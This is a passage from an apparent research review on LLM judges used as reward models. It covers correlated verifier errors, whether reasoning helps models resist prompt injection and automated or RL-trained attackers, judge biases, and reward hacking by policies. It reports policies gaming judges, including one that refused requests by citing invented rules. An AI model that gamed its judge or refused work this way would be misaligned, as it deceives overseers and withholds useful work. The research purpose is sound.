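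Random reward errors sometimes do little harm. In one of the reviewed experiments, a policy reached 72.0% on a set of competition maths problems after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without the flips. But a different model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, and in another study, flipping the rewards of just 10% of individual answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Voting could recover some of these losses. However, the runs that ended in collapse or a long plateau mostly involved false positives that the policy could learn to trigger, and repeated votes from the same judge don't remove those errors.

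The calculations above also treat errors on different answers as unrelated. Xin (2026) tested this in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, using rule-based checkers on about 25,000 groups of eight answers to maths problems. Errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53. By the formula for effective votes, eight answers with this correlation carry as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent answers.

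Part of the correlation may come from prompt difficulty, since a checker could err more often on all the answers to a hard problem. Another likely cause is the form of the answer. The correlation was close to zero when the answers contained units such as "cm", but 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. If a checker can't parse a certain kind of expression, it will fail on every answer in the group that uses it.

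When the checker wrongly rejects every answer in a GRPO group, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The error matters more when it affects only some of the answers, because the policy then learns to avoid that form of answer. Resampling a rule-based checker can't correct the error, because the checker gives the same verdict each time.

Xin argues that adding more checkers to a majority vote doesn't help, because the correlation between errors comes from the group of answers, not from the panel of checkers. That seems too strong. On a sample of fractions labelled by people, a checker that required an exact match was right 72.0% of the time, and one that compared numerical values was right 98.7% of the time. Adding checkers that compare numerical values could correct many of the errors in a group at once.

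### Making the votes more independent

Using models from different developers did little to make votes more varied in Kohli's tests. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.44 when they came from the same developer and 0.39 when they came from different ones. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different developers. A panel of seven judges, the best from each developer, was equivalent to only 1.93 independent votes, fewer than the full panel.

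Changes to the prompt had little effect in the same study. Rewording it, reversing the order of the labels or sampling at a higher temperature left the panel at 2.15 to 2.17 effective votes. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the figure to 1.94. All nine judges received the same prompt each time, so the study doesn't show the effect of giving different judges different prompts.

That approach may work better. Removing the question from the prompt nearly eliminated one Qwen judge's false positives in maths, so a vote with the question and a vote without it would often disagree about a worthless answer. If both votes had to accept an answer, most of those answers would fail. This would work less well for open-ended tasks, where the judge needs to see the question.

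DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy gains show that judgments based on new principles differ in useful ways, but they don't show whether new principles also protect against errors that the model makes under any criteria. The model may write four sets of principles and miss the same false claim with each one.

A panel can also correct for shared errors when it combines its votes. CARE treats each judge's score as a mixture of the answer's quality and other influences that sway several judges at once, such as length or style, and estimates both from the pattern of scores. In its test on six trivial answers, the panel's false-positive rates ranged from 44% to 67% without this correction and from 0% to 50% with it. The corrected panel no longer accepted two of the answers, but it still accepted three others about 40% of the time or more.

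Kohli found much smaller gains from other ways of weighting votes. The best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters, even though some of the methods used the correct labels to set the weights. Both studies used fixed sets of answers. CARE usually assumes that quality is the strongest influence the judges share, and a policy that fills its answers with one successful trick could violate that assumption.

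Without such an assumption, an error that all the judges share can't be detected from their scores. Afrin and Shihab prove this by substitution. If every judge overrates an answer by two points, the scores are the same as if the answer were two points better and every judge had rated it correctly. Disagreement between judges is only evidence of the errors that averaging would reduce anyway, so a panel can agree closely and still be easy to exploit.

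Detecting an error that the whole panel shares requires a measure of quality from outside the panel. One stronger judge is not enough, because its own random errors look exactly like an error shared by the panel. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside measures whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact checker and a judge outside the panel.

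## Does more reasoning make language models harder to attack?

Voting leaves a judge's bias in place because all the sampled judgments share it. Longer reasoning might reduce the bias if it helps the judge notice that an answer is empty or that a sum is wrong. Much of the evidence for this comes from security research, which measures how often an attacker can make a model break its instructions. Such an attacker is similar to a policy that games its judge, because both write text for another model to read and succeed when that model produces an output it shouldn't.

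### Attacker effort against reasoning effort

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) attacked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They measured how often the attacks succeeded at each combination of attacker effort and amount of model reasoning. They did not train the models to resist these attacks, and they increased reasoning with the same setting that improves the models' performance on ordinary problems.

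The simplest tasks were arithmetic and competition maths. Each prompt told the model to ignore a marked block of text, whose contents the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In a browsing task, the model had to find a fact on a web page where the researchers had planted instructions to output a certain word. Another task used rules from OpenAI's specification that clearly define what counts as a violation. The last tasks were requests for harmful help, such as how to plagiarize without getting caught. Even human graders often disagree about whether an answer to such a request is acceptable.

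One attack filled the prompt with examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted, with effort measured in tokens. Another used a second language model, which was told how each attempt had failed and tried again, up to 25 times. For the maths tasks, the researchers also optimized the numerical vectors that a model processes in place of words, which requires access to the model's internals.

On the maths tasks, longer attacks succeeded more often, but at every attack length the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. In the browsing task, it reached zero in most settings. With harmful requests, however, the automated attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning, often by rewording a request until it no longer had a harmful purpose. The model then gave general information that its rules arguably allowed, and the grader counted this as a successful attack.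 Zaremba and colleagues attribute the result to a mismatch between the grader and the rules, which more reasoning could not fix.

Forty people also attacked o1-preview by hand, without knowing which of five reasoning levels they faced. They found 20 successful prompts at each level, which the researchers then tried at the other four.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
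| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest reasoning level doubled the attackers' work but did not stop them. Attack prompts from other levels worked about half as often at the highest level as at the lowest, and almost all of that drop had occurred by level 3.

More reasoning did not always make attacks less successful. When the attacker tried to make the model output seven times the correct answer, the success rate first rose with more reasoning and then fell, probably because a model that barely reasons can't follow such an instruction. At every reasoning setting except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in cases of median length. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops,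 though a confusing input could also cause both the long reasoning and the failure. Attackers can also try to cut the reasoning short. One such attack made o1-mini reason much less and fail more often, while o1-preview resisted it better.

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to respond safely under attack:

- It can separate the parts of its input, such as instructions and data.
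- A specification exists that settles what is allowed and how to resolve conflicts.
- The model knows that specification.
- It can apply the specification to a particular case, including cases unlike its training data.

Their experiments concern only the last condition. They compare the specification to the law and the model to a court, which is helped by more time to apply a clear law correctly but still needs someone to write the law.

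### Open models and visible reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, ran similar tests on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled reasoning length with a method called budget forcing. When a model reaches a set number of tokens, the software ends its reasoning and asks for the final answer. If the model stops early, the software adds a word that prompts it to continue. The budgets ranged from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

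QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, ignored about 35% of the instructions that researchers planted in its data when it had the smallest reasoning budget, and about 75% when it had the largest. It also protected a secret key in its prompt in about 80% of cases, up from 60%. Wu and colleagues attribute these gains to the explicit rules in their prompts, such as an instruction not to follow commands in the data. More reasoning made little difference on harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every budget.

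The trend reversed when the researchers examined the reasoning instead of the final answer. They now counted an attack as successful if the forbidden content appeared anywhere in the reasoning. By this measure, the robustness of R1-Qwen-14B to planted instructions fell from about 90% with 100 tokens to below 20% with 16,000. Wu and colleagues explain this with a simple calculation. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something forbidden, then for L tokens

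P(at least one forbidden token) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

With p = 0.0001, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

A model can discuss a planted instruction, reject it and still answer correctly, so this result doesn't show that longer reasoning made the models obey attackers more often. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that visible reasoning matters little if the attacker only cares about the final output, though it does matter when the reasoning contains a secret or dangerous advice. They didn't test an attacker who reads the reasoning and adapts to it.

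Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the danger if a model can use tools while it thinks. In a simulation of this, a Phi-4 reasoning model with a budget of 100 tokens avoided unsafe tool calls in every case, but with a budget of 8,000 it avoided them in only about 87% of cases.

### Does reasoning need robustness to build on?

More reasoning only modestly protected o1 against altered images. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version that accepts images on pictures altered to deceive AI models. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time with little reasoning and 39% of the time with the most. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can reason its way past an attack only if it perceives the altered input well enough to follow instructions about it. Their RICH hypothesis is that extra compute protects a model more when its training data resembles the components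 of the attacked input. If so, training a model against attacks should also increase the protection it gets from later reasoning.

They compared three versions of LLaVA, a small model that answers questions about images. One had no training against attacks, one had a little and one had a lot. The attacker changed an image step by step until the model misnamed an object's shape, colour or texture. As a crude way to add compute, the researchers put a true description of the object in the prompt, told the model to trust it over the image, and repeated it up to five times.

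Adding five copies raised the number of steps the attacker needed from 6.2 to 7.4 against the untrained version, from 6.7 to 9.2 against the lightly trained one, and from 25.4 to 63.2 against the most robust one. This fits the hypothesis, but against the most robust version, the first copy alone raised the number to 50.8. That copy gave the model the right answer for the first time, so most of the gain came from new information rather than extra compute.

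In a better test of reasoning, the same models described an altered picture in words before classifying it. Accuracy rose from 38.0% to 44.5% for the untrained version, from 56.0% to 65.5% for the lightly trained one and from 62.0% to 73.0% for the most robust. McDonald and colleagues stress that only the last two gains are significant at the 1% level. But the first would be significant at the more common 5% level, and gains of 6.5 and 9.5 points are hard to tell apart with only 200 pictures. Two much larger models without this training gained 0.5 and 5 points.

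Results from InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter model that can reason at length, support the hypothesis more directly. Thousands of tokens of reasoning gave it little protection until the researchers retrained the part that encodes images. More robustness did not always bring a larger gain from reasoning, though. Versions whose training put the most weight on resisting attacks gained less, possibly because training had already produced most of the possible improvement.

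### Measurements on newer models

OpenAI has since replaced the o1 models, and reasoning has a smaller and less consistent effect on newer models. Anthropic tested three of its models with and without extended thinking for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, a report released with the model in February 2026. The attacks were prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in content that the model processes for a user. The table shows the attacks' success rates in per cent, first without thinking and then with it, before Anthropic added separate safeguards.

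| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts | 0 → 0 | 17.5 → 10.0 | 87.5 → 70.0 |
| Computer use, 1 attempt | 20.0 → 17.8 | 35.4 → 28.0 | 19.0 → 41.8 |
| Computer use, 200 attempts | 85.7 → 78.6 | 85.7 → 78.6 | 92.9 → 92.9 |
| Browser, 10 attempts | 2.8 → 2.1 | 16.2 → 18.8 | 49.4 → 54.2 |

Thinking usually made attacks slightly less successful, but sometimes it made them more successful. The computer-use figures for 200 attempts are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the test had only 14 scenarios and that the drop from 85.7% to 78.6% would be a difference of one scenario. On an external benchmark, thinking raised the success rate against Opus 4.6 from 14.8% to 21.7% after 100 attempts. Anthropic could not see the test cases and had no explanation. It found no such reversal for Opus 4.6 in its other tests, though the table shows three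 reversals for the older models.

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model to write prompt injections. Its attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra succeeded 19.4% of the time at low reasoning effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. With ten attempts, they succeeded at least once 48.4%, 45.0% and 43.6% of the time, respectively. The attacker was trained only against the medium setting, so training it against the high setting might recover some of the lost success.

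In other results, reasoning made models easier to attack. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) reports that thinking raised the success rate of attacks on Qwen-Flash in nearly all scenarios, in one case from 33% to 66%. Thinking may have made the model better at carrying out the planted task but not at recognizing the attack. The early rise in attack success against o1 has a similar explanation.

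*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) measures how much of the variation in outcomes is already fixed when an AI agent reads a planted instruction. Turning on thinking lowered this share by 0.24, on a scale from 0 to 1, so part of the decision moved into the reasoning, and repeated runs on the same input can end differently. This could make models easier or harder to attack. If judges behave the same way, reasoning would turn some of their bias into noise, which voting can reduce.

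New models have improved robustness much more than thinking has. With thinking off, the browser attacks succeeded in 16.2% of scenarios against Opus 4.5 and in 2.8% against Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that every such attack failed against Claude Opus 5 across 129 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is the company's most robust yet on an external prompt injection benchmark.

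### From an attacker to a policy

Applying these results to judges assumes that a judge scoring a policy is in much the same situation as a model under attack. In some respects, the judge is less exposed to attack. A policy normally receives only a score and never sees the judge's reasoning, so the reversal that Wu and colleagues found would rarely matter. It could matter if developers pass the judge's critiques to the policy as feedback, or if the judge uses tools while it reads an answer. Developers also control the judge's settings, so they can fix the length of its reasoning or discard verdicts that came from unusually short or long reasoning.

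A policy can also earn reward by giving good answers, whereas an attacker succeeds only by fooling the model. Yin and colleagues explicitly told their attacker to do so, while a policy responds to ordinary requests and has to come across an exploit by chance. The option of earning reward with good answers protects the judge least on hard prompts, where such answers are rare.

The lack of a clear quality standard is a bigger problem. Reasoning helped o1 most when a clear rule settled every case. A judge that compares a short maths answer with a reference nearly has such a rule, but a judge of essays or medical advice does not. A policy can then satisfy the wording of the criteria without writing a good answer, much as the automated attacker reworded harmful requests until the responses no longer clearly broke a rule. Longer reasoning might only make the judge apply the flawed criteria more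 consistently.

Judging also differs from the maths experiments, where the model could solve the problem without using the attacker's text. A judge has to read that text closely because it is the answer being judged. The browsing task is closer to judging, since the web page contained both the fact and the planted instructions. But an out-of-place command is easier to notice than a false step in a proof. The vector attacks on o1 were most effective when the user's task was hard and the attacker's goal was easy. Judging often fits that description, because a long proof is hard to check and the attacker only needs the judge to output one word accepting it.

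If the RICH hypothesis extends from images to text, reasoning will protect a judge least against answers unlike anything in its training data. Policies produce such answers under optimization, including the single symbols and gibberish that Huang and colleagues observed. Developers would then need to train the judge on known exploits before extra reasoning could help much. But McDonald and colleagues tested only models that process images, and o1 resisted many text attacks without such training.

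The more answers a judge scores, the more likely it is to be fooled at least once. Suppose each of a policy's answers has a one in 10,000 chance of fooling it, independently of the others. An attacker with 25 attempts at that rate would succeed 0.25% of the time, but over the 76,800 answers in one of Lyu and colleagues' training runs, at least one success would be almost certain. If longer reasoning blocked 90% of the answers that would have fooled the judge, the chance of at least one success in the run would still be 54%.

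A policy also learns from each success, and it may need only a few to improve. Yin and colleagues trained an attacker using a method based on GRPO. One version had trained only against a weak model, and it failed in all 1,800 attempts against GPT-5.6-Terra. Further training against Terra raised its success rate to just 0.9%, because it had almost no successes to learn from. Another version had first trained against GPT-5.6-Luna, which is less robust than Terra, and it began with a 1.9% success rate against Terra. Training against Terra raised this to 29.2% on the same set of tasks.

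Extra reasoning could therefore prevent an exploit if it makes early successes so rare that training never reinforces them. Higher reasoning effort lowered the success rate for Terra from 19.4% to 17.6%, which would still leave a policy plenty of successes to learn from. Replacing a weak judge with a stronger one partway through training could backfire, because the policy might learn exploits against the weak judge that still occasionally work on the stronger one. This would give it the same head start that Luna gave the attacker.

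## Are reasoning judges less swayed by irrelevant cues?

A policy can exploit a judge without any obvious attack, for example by writing longer answers or adding more citations if the judge favours them. Researchers measure such preferences with a planted-cue test. They record the judge's verdict on two answers to a question, one of which people have labelled as better. Then they add something irrelevant to quality, such as a claim that most people prefer the worse answer, and ask the judge again.

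*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) traces research on irrelevant cues to Zheng and colleagues, who in 2023 described three biases in models that judged chat assistants, including preferences for longer answers and for answers in a certain position. Later studies added other cues, such as a claimed majority view, rich formatting and invented references.

There are two common ways to count the changed verdicts:

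robustness rate = verdicts that stay the same / all verdicts

bias sensitivity rate = verdicts that go from right to wrong / verdicts that were right without the cue

Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 pairs. When researchers add a cue favouring the worse answers, 12 of those 80 verdicts become wrong and 4 of the other 20 become right. The judge's accuracy falls from 80% to 72%. Its robustness rate is 84%, and its bias sensitivity rate is 15%.

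Some verdicts change through random sampling alone, so an inconsistent judge can look easy to sway even when the cue has little effect. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, gave one model maths questions with and without a claimed majority view. Its accuracy was 37% both times, but 52% of its verdicts differed.

The test also leaves out ordinary mistakes. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a bias, such as a preference for confident answers, from a judgment error, such as accepting a wrong square root. The distinction helps diagnose a judge, but a policy can exploit both biases and errors.

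### The same judge with thinking on and off

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest comparison. It used Qwen3, a family of open models whose thinking can be switched on or off, so both versions of each judge had the same parameters. On Reward Bench, thinking raised average accuracy by about 10 points at every size tested: from 52.0% to 62.0% with 0.6 billion parameters, from 67.6% to 77.9% with 1.7 billion, and from 79.1% to 89.7% with 4 billion. For the largest model, thinking took 1.8 times as much computation as a single direct verdict. Combining several direct verdicts took three times as much and added less than one point of accuracy.

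The planted-cue tests covered only the 4-billion-parameter model. The table shows how consistent its verdicts were, in per cent, first without thinking and then with it.

| Cue | All categories tested | Maths and code |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the opposite order | 83.4 → 91.3 | 76.4 → 96.4 |
| Claimed majority view | 86.6 → 91.8 | 84.5 → 95.5 |
| Name of a known system, or "human expert" | 91.2 → 93.2 | 86.5 → 96.6 |
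| Demographic group | 87.8 → 93.2 | 84.0 → 95.6 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 89.2 → 93.8 | 84.4 → 96.6 |
| Longer version of the worse answer | 73.9 → 83.5 | 88.3 → 95.1 |

Average consistency rose from about 85% to 91%, mostly because of gains in maths and code. Across the first five cues, thinking added 13 points of consistency in those two areas, but only 2.4 points in chat and safety. Some of this probably follows from the gain in accuracy, since a judge that has found the error in a solution is less likely to change its verdict because the solution is popular.

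The judge was least consistent when the cue was extra length, both with and without thinking, but thinking also helped most against this cue. The weakness was in difficult chat comparisons, where thinking raised consistency from 59.5% to 71.9%. In maths and code, the judge resisted extra length better than any other cue even without thinking. The name of an answer's source was the only cue for which thinking sometimes lowered consistency by more than a fraction of a point. In difficult chat comparisons, consistency against this cue fell from 85.7% to 83.7%, a difference small enough to be chance.

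Length is also hard to test as an irrelevant cue, because a longer answer is often better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) distinguishes padded answers from answers that are longer because the shorter version is incomplete. All the judges preferred complete answers to incomplete ones. Three also favoured padding, while a Claude model leaned against it and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. A judge that ignored length would do worse when one of the answers is incomplete.

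### Reasoning judges compared with other judges

Zhou and colleagues tested 12 cues on judges from several developers. For most cues, they had a Gemini model rewrite pairs of answers so that only the worse answer contained the cue. A stronger Gemini model then checked whether the better answer was still better, and pairs that failed this check were removed. Two people reviewed 100 of the remaining pairs and agreed in 97 cases. The filter also removed pairs on which the cue had fooled the stronger model, so the test may understate how often strong judges fail.

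They conclude that strong reasoning helps judges resist bias, and name Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini as examples. The table gives bias sensitivity rates (in per cent, lower is better) for these three and for two models they don't count as reasoning judges, Kimi-K2 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The style cues row averages the rates for length, citations, formatting, confidence, flattery, emotional tone and concrete detail, weighted by the number of test pairs.

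| Cue | Claude 3.7 | R1 | o4-mini | Kimi-K2 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11.2 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 13.0 | 36.2 |
| Invented citation | 3.1 | 10.6 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 20.9 |
| Attractive formatting | 22.1 | 17.6 | 13.7 | 12.2 | 42.2 |
| Claimed majority view | 19.5 | 15.1 | 8.8 | 22.6 | 31.0 |
| Position | 9.6 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 25.4 | 30.0 |
| Seven style cues | 7.7 | 12.2 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 24.5 |
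| All 12 cues | 10.2 | 11.8 | 12.3 | 12.4 | 26.9 |

The reasoning judges do far better than Qwen2.5-7B, but so does Kimi-K2, whose overall rate is almost the same as o4-mini's. The gap with Qwen2.5-7B could be due to model size or training rather than reasoning, since no judge in this comparison appears both with and without reasoning.

The reasoning judges are clearly less swayed by answer position than Kimi-K2. But a policy can't choose where its answer appears in the prompt, and developers can cancel a preference for one position by asking for a verdict in both orders. Kimi-K2 was swayed less often than R1 or o4-mini by style, which a policy does control. Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model that writes no reasoning, was also swayed by style cues less often than R1 and o4-mini, at a rate of about 9.5%.

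The evidence that reasoning helps judges resist irrelevant cues is even weaker after correcting for noise. The cues always favour the worse answer, so when a verdict changes from wrong to right, the judge probably isn't following the cue. Kimi-K2 had 437 changes from right to wrong and 340 from wrong to right, a net loss of 2.2 percentage points of accuracy. R1 had 444 and 222, a net loss of 4.9 points.

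### Phrases that imitate reflection

Wang and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about reasoning. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same family. They also compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a version trained on R1's outputs. They used eight datasets of 100 items each. Four contained pairs of answers with preference labels, and four contained ten-option factual questions in maths, chemistry, history and psychology.

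Telling R1 that a majority favoured the wrong answer cut its accuracy on one preference dataset from 73% to 37%. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to this cue, but their matched pairs suggest that reasoning models are less vulnerable. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after adding the cue.

| Cue and type of question | V3 | R1 | Llama | Llama trained on R1 |
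|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority view, preferences | −32.5 | −20.5 | −36.5 | −27.8 |
| Majority view, facts | −3.3 | −2.3 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| Invented authority, preferences | −0.3 | +2.5 | −0.8 | +3.0 |
| Invented authority, facts | −22.0 | −11.3 | −13.8 | −19.8 |

When judging preferences, both reasoning models lost less accuracy to the claimed majority than their counterparts, but GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, lost only 7.3 points. On factual questions, an invented authority reduced R1's accuracy less than V3's, but reduced the accuracy of the reasoning version of Llama more than the original's. Small differences in the table mean little, because the Llama reasoning model's accuracy on the maths questions without a cue varied from 37% to 57% between experiments.

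R1 was right 81% of the time when the better of two answers came second and 70% when it came first. Wang and colleagues suspected that reasoning models treat the first answer as a draft and the second as the conclusion, because their training examples have that form. To test this, they separated the two answers with a phrase that sounded like someone pausing to reconsider. The judges' preference for the second answer grew, an effect Wang and colleagues call superficial reflection bias.

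The bias may have less to do with reasoning than its name suggests. V3 favoured the second answer more strongly than R1 did, with an accuracy of 89% when the better answer came second and 55% when it came first. Wang and colleagues attribute V3's behaviour to training data that the DeepSeek models share. Zhou and colleagues later tested much the same phrase, always with the better answer first. The phrase changed 8.5% to 11.9% of the correct verdicts of their three reasoning judges, 8.7% of Kimi-K2's and 33.7% of Qwen2.5-7B's. A phrase that imitates reflection can sway a judge, but these results don't show that reasoning judges are especially prone to this.

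### When more reasoning makes a judge more accurate

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, measured static accuracy rather than resistance to cues. They tested Qwen3 models on three benchmarks with thinking on and off. Thinking raised overall accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4-billion model and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8-billion model. The gains were concentrated in maths and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, thinking helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy.

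Their examples suggest that reasoning helps by giving the judge a better basis for its choice than the amount of detail in an answer. In one maths problem, the judge had to choose between answers to how many factors of 7 there are in the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. Without thinking, it chose the wrong answer because the explanation was more detailed. When it used thinking, it calculated that the count is 8, because seven of the numbers are multiples of 7 and 49 contributes an extra factor. It then rejected the answer that had missed the extra factor.

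Judging answers to a question about why Mars looks red did not require such work. One answer named iron oxide and the other named copper oxide, and the judge chose correctly in both modes.

On a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, the judge picked the right answer without thinking but the wrong one after thinking. While thinking, it criticized the better answer over side issues, such as its advice to focus on the dominant arm. Zhang and colleagues say the reasoning widened the scope of the evaluation too far. Missing knowledge probably contributed too, since reasoning can't reliably supply a fact the model hasn't learned. The correct verdict was also poorly reasoned, because the judge preferred that answer partly for being more detailed.

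A judge that thinks about every question can be less accurate than one that thinks about only some. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, called a router, to decide when a judge should think. With two Llama-based judges, thinking on every question gave 79.9% accuracy and used 4.1 times as many tokens as never thinking, while the router reached 80.9% with 2.9 times as many. Letting the judge itself decide did not work, because Qwen3 answered yes more than 99% of the time when asked whether it needed to think about a question.

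### How far the studies conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions each study used. RewardBench contains many maths and coding problems, while half of JudgeBench, one of the benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used, consists of knowledge questions, so even the same judge would have different averages on the two. Jayarao and colleagues found a large gain even in difficult chat comparisons, from 60.1% to 78.8%, but many of these include an attractive answer that doesn't follow the user's instruction, which the judge can check. *Judging the Judges* reports a similar result on a benchmark of this kind, where asking for step-by-step reasoning was the best single strategy for three judges.

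When there is nothing definite to check, a reasoning judge can come up with reasons to support an irrelevant cue. Wang and colleagues show a chain of thought in which R1 first notes that two answers contain the same facts. After reading that most people prefer one of them, it looks for a reason and concludes that this answer provides more context. The cue has changed the criteria R1 uses to reach its verdict. In another example, R1 expresses doubt about an option in a history question but chooses it because a fictitious professor has endorsed it.

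A judge's explanation doesn't always show that an irrelevant cue influenced its verdict. According to *The Silent Judge* (2025), labels giving an answer's age or author shifted the verdicts of GPT-4o and a Gemini model, by up to 22% in one test. The labels never appeared in the judges' explanations.

The reasoning shown with an answer can mislead a judge too. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, showed judges the chain of thought behind each answer. Weak judges often accepted wrong answers that came with fluent reasoning. Strong judges could partly use the reasoning as evidence, but reasoning that merely looked good still misled them. A judge that thinks for longer has more opportunity to check the claims in that reasoning, but also to build on them.

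Prompts that target bias follow the same pattern. Wang and colleagues asked judges to reflect on whether they were biased, without naming specific biases. In chemistry, this raised R1's accuracy from 81% to 92% when it was shown a claimed majority view. On a preference dataset, it raised accuracy only from 50% to 57%, while a prompt that warned against specific biases raised it to 68% and worked examples to 75%. Similarly, in the safety category of Reward Bench, a written rubric gave the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 explicit criteria to check, and the model scored 95.3% without thinking, compared with 87.7% when it used thinking but had no rubric.

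The effect of model size is less clear. The only tests that switch thinking on and off while adding cues used a single 4-billion-parameter model. In the accuracy tests by Zhang and colleagues, thinking corrected fewer verdicts in larger models, because those models were already right more often without it. The gain from thinking may therefore be smaller for the large models that developers would prefer as judges. The studies of larger models mostly compare different models, so they can't show whether this is so.

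### Cues that don't adapt

Researchers choose the cues in all these tests before they see how the judge responds. Developers can train a judge to resist a known list of cues. Zhou and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B, using examples in which the cue accompanied a worse answer, and the judge's bias sensitivity rate fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The rate was 20.7% after the same training without those examples and 14.3% when they left written reasoning out of the first stage of training, so the examples mattered more than the reasoning did.

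The trained judge was also right more often with the cues (77.4%) than without them (72.1%). The filter may have made the pairs with cues easier, or the judge may have learned to treat citations, confidence or neat formatting as signs of a bad answer. The second would be a new bias, and a policy trained against this judge could learn to leave out useful references.

Averages over many cues are also a poor measure of what a policy could gain, because training reinforces whichever cue works best. Across all the cues, o4-mini changed 12.3% of its correct verdicts, but it changed 30.5% when the worse answer was longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 10.2% overall and 22.1% for attractive formatting. A policy can also combine several cues in one answer.

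## What happens when a policy is trained against a reasoning judge?

The cues in these tests are fixed, while a policy in training keeps adjusting its answers to the judge's scores. Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale studied what reasoning adds to a judge when a policy is trained against it. A much larger judge gave high ratings to the policies trained against their reasoning judges. But the policy they examined most closely had learned to refuse requests by citing invented rules and to praise its own refusals, and both the training judge and the larger judge accepted this.

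### How the judges learned to judge

Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. They had it label a large set of answers, then used the labels to train smaller judges based on Qwen3 models. The non-reasoning judges (1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters) learned to output only a score. The reasoning judges (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) first learned to imitate the gold judge's chains of thought, a step called distillation. They were then trained with GRPO, with rewards for reaching the gold judge's verdicts.

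To measure how closely a judge matched the gold judge, the researchers used a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The agreement score is multiplied by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 41.7 before it was trained as a judge and 87.8 afterwards.

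The researchers then used each training judge to train policies starting from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. At various points in training, both the training judge and the gold judge scored the policy's answers to a separate set of test prompts. The gold judge's scores never entered the policy's reward, but the gold judge was not fully independent because every training judge had been trained on its outputs.

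The judges' instructions already included some defences. In a preliminary study, policies had learned to write text aimed at the judge, so the researchers placed each answer between markers and told the judge to treat everything between them as the answer. They also told it to rate an answer as very poor if it seemed designed to get a high score.

### Scores during training

Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. Most eventually received the highest possible score, 9, from the judge they were trained against, while their scores from the gold judge fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and let the policy reach a higher gold score first, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. With that judge and the Llama policy, the researchers also tried four strengths of a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and none prevented the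 fall.

Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also came close to the maximum training score, but this time the gold judge's scores rose too and were still high at the end of training. They rose fairly slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. Liu and colleagues suggest that the policies had by then explored enough to discover an effective strategy. A shorter experiment, such as the 300-step runs by Lyu and colleagues, would have missed this acceleration.

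Policies trained against the smallest reasoning judge reached a higher peak score from the gold judge than policies trained against a non-reasoning judge of the same size. Their scores still declined later, but less severely.

The researchers also ran the gold judge at low, medium and high reasoning effort, collected its chains of thought at each setting, and trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on each collection.

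| Effort | Average thinking tokens | Agreement with gold judge | Policies, as rated by the gold judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking than with medium effort |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 | Stronger, especially the Qwen2.5 policy |
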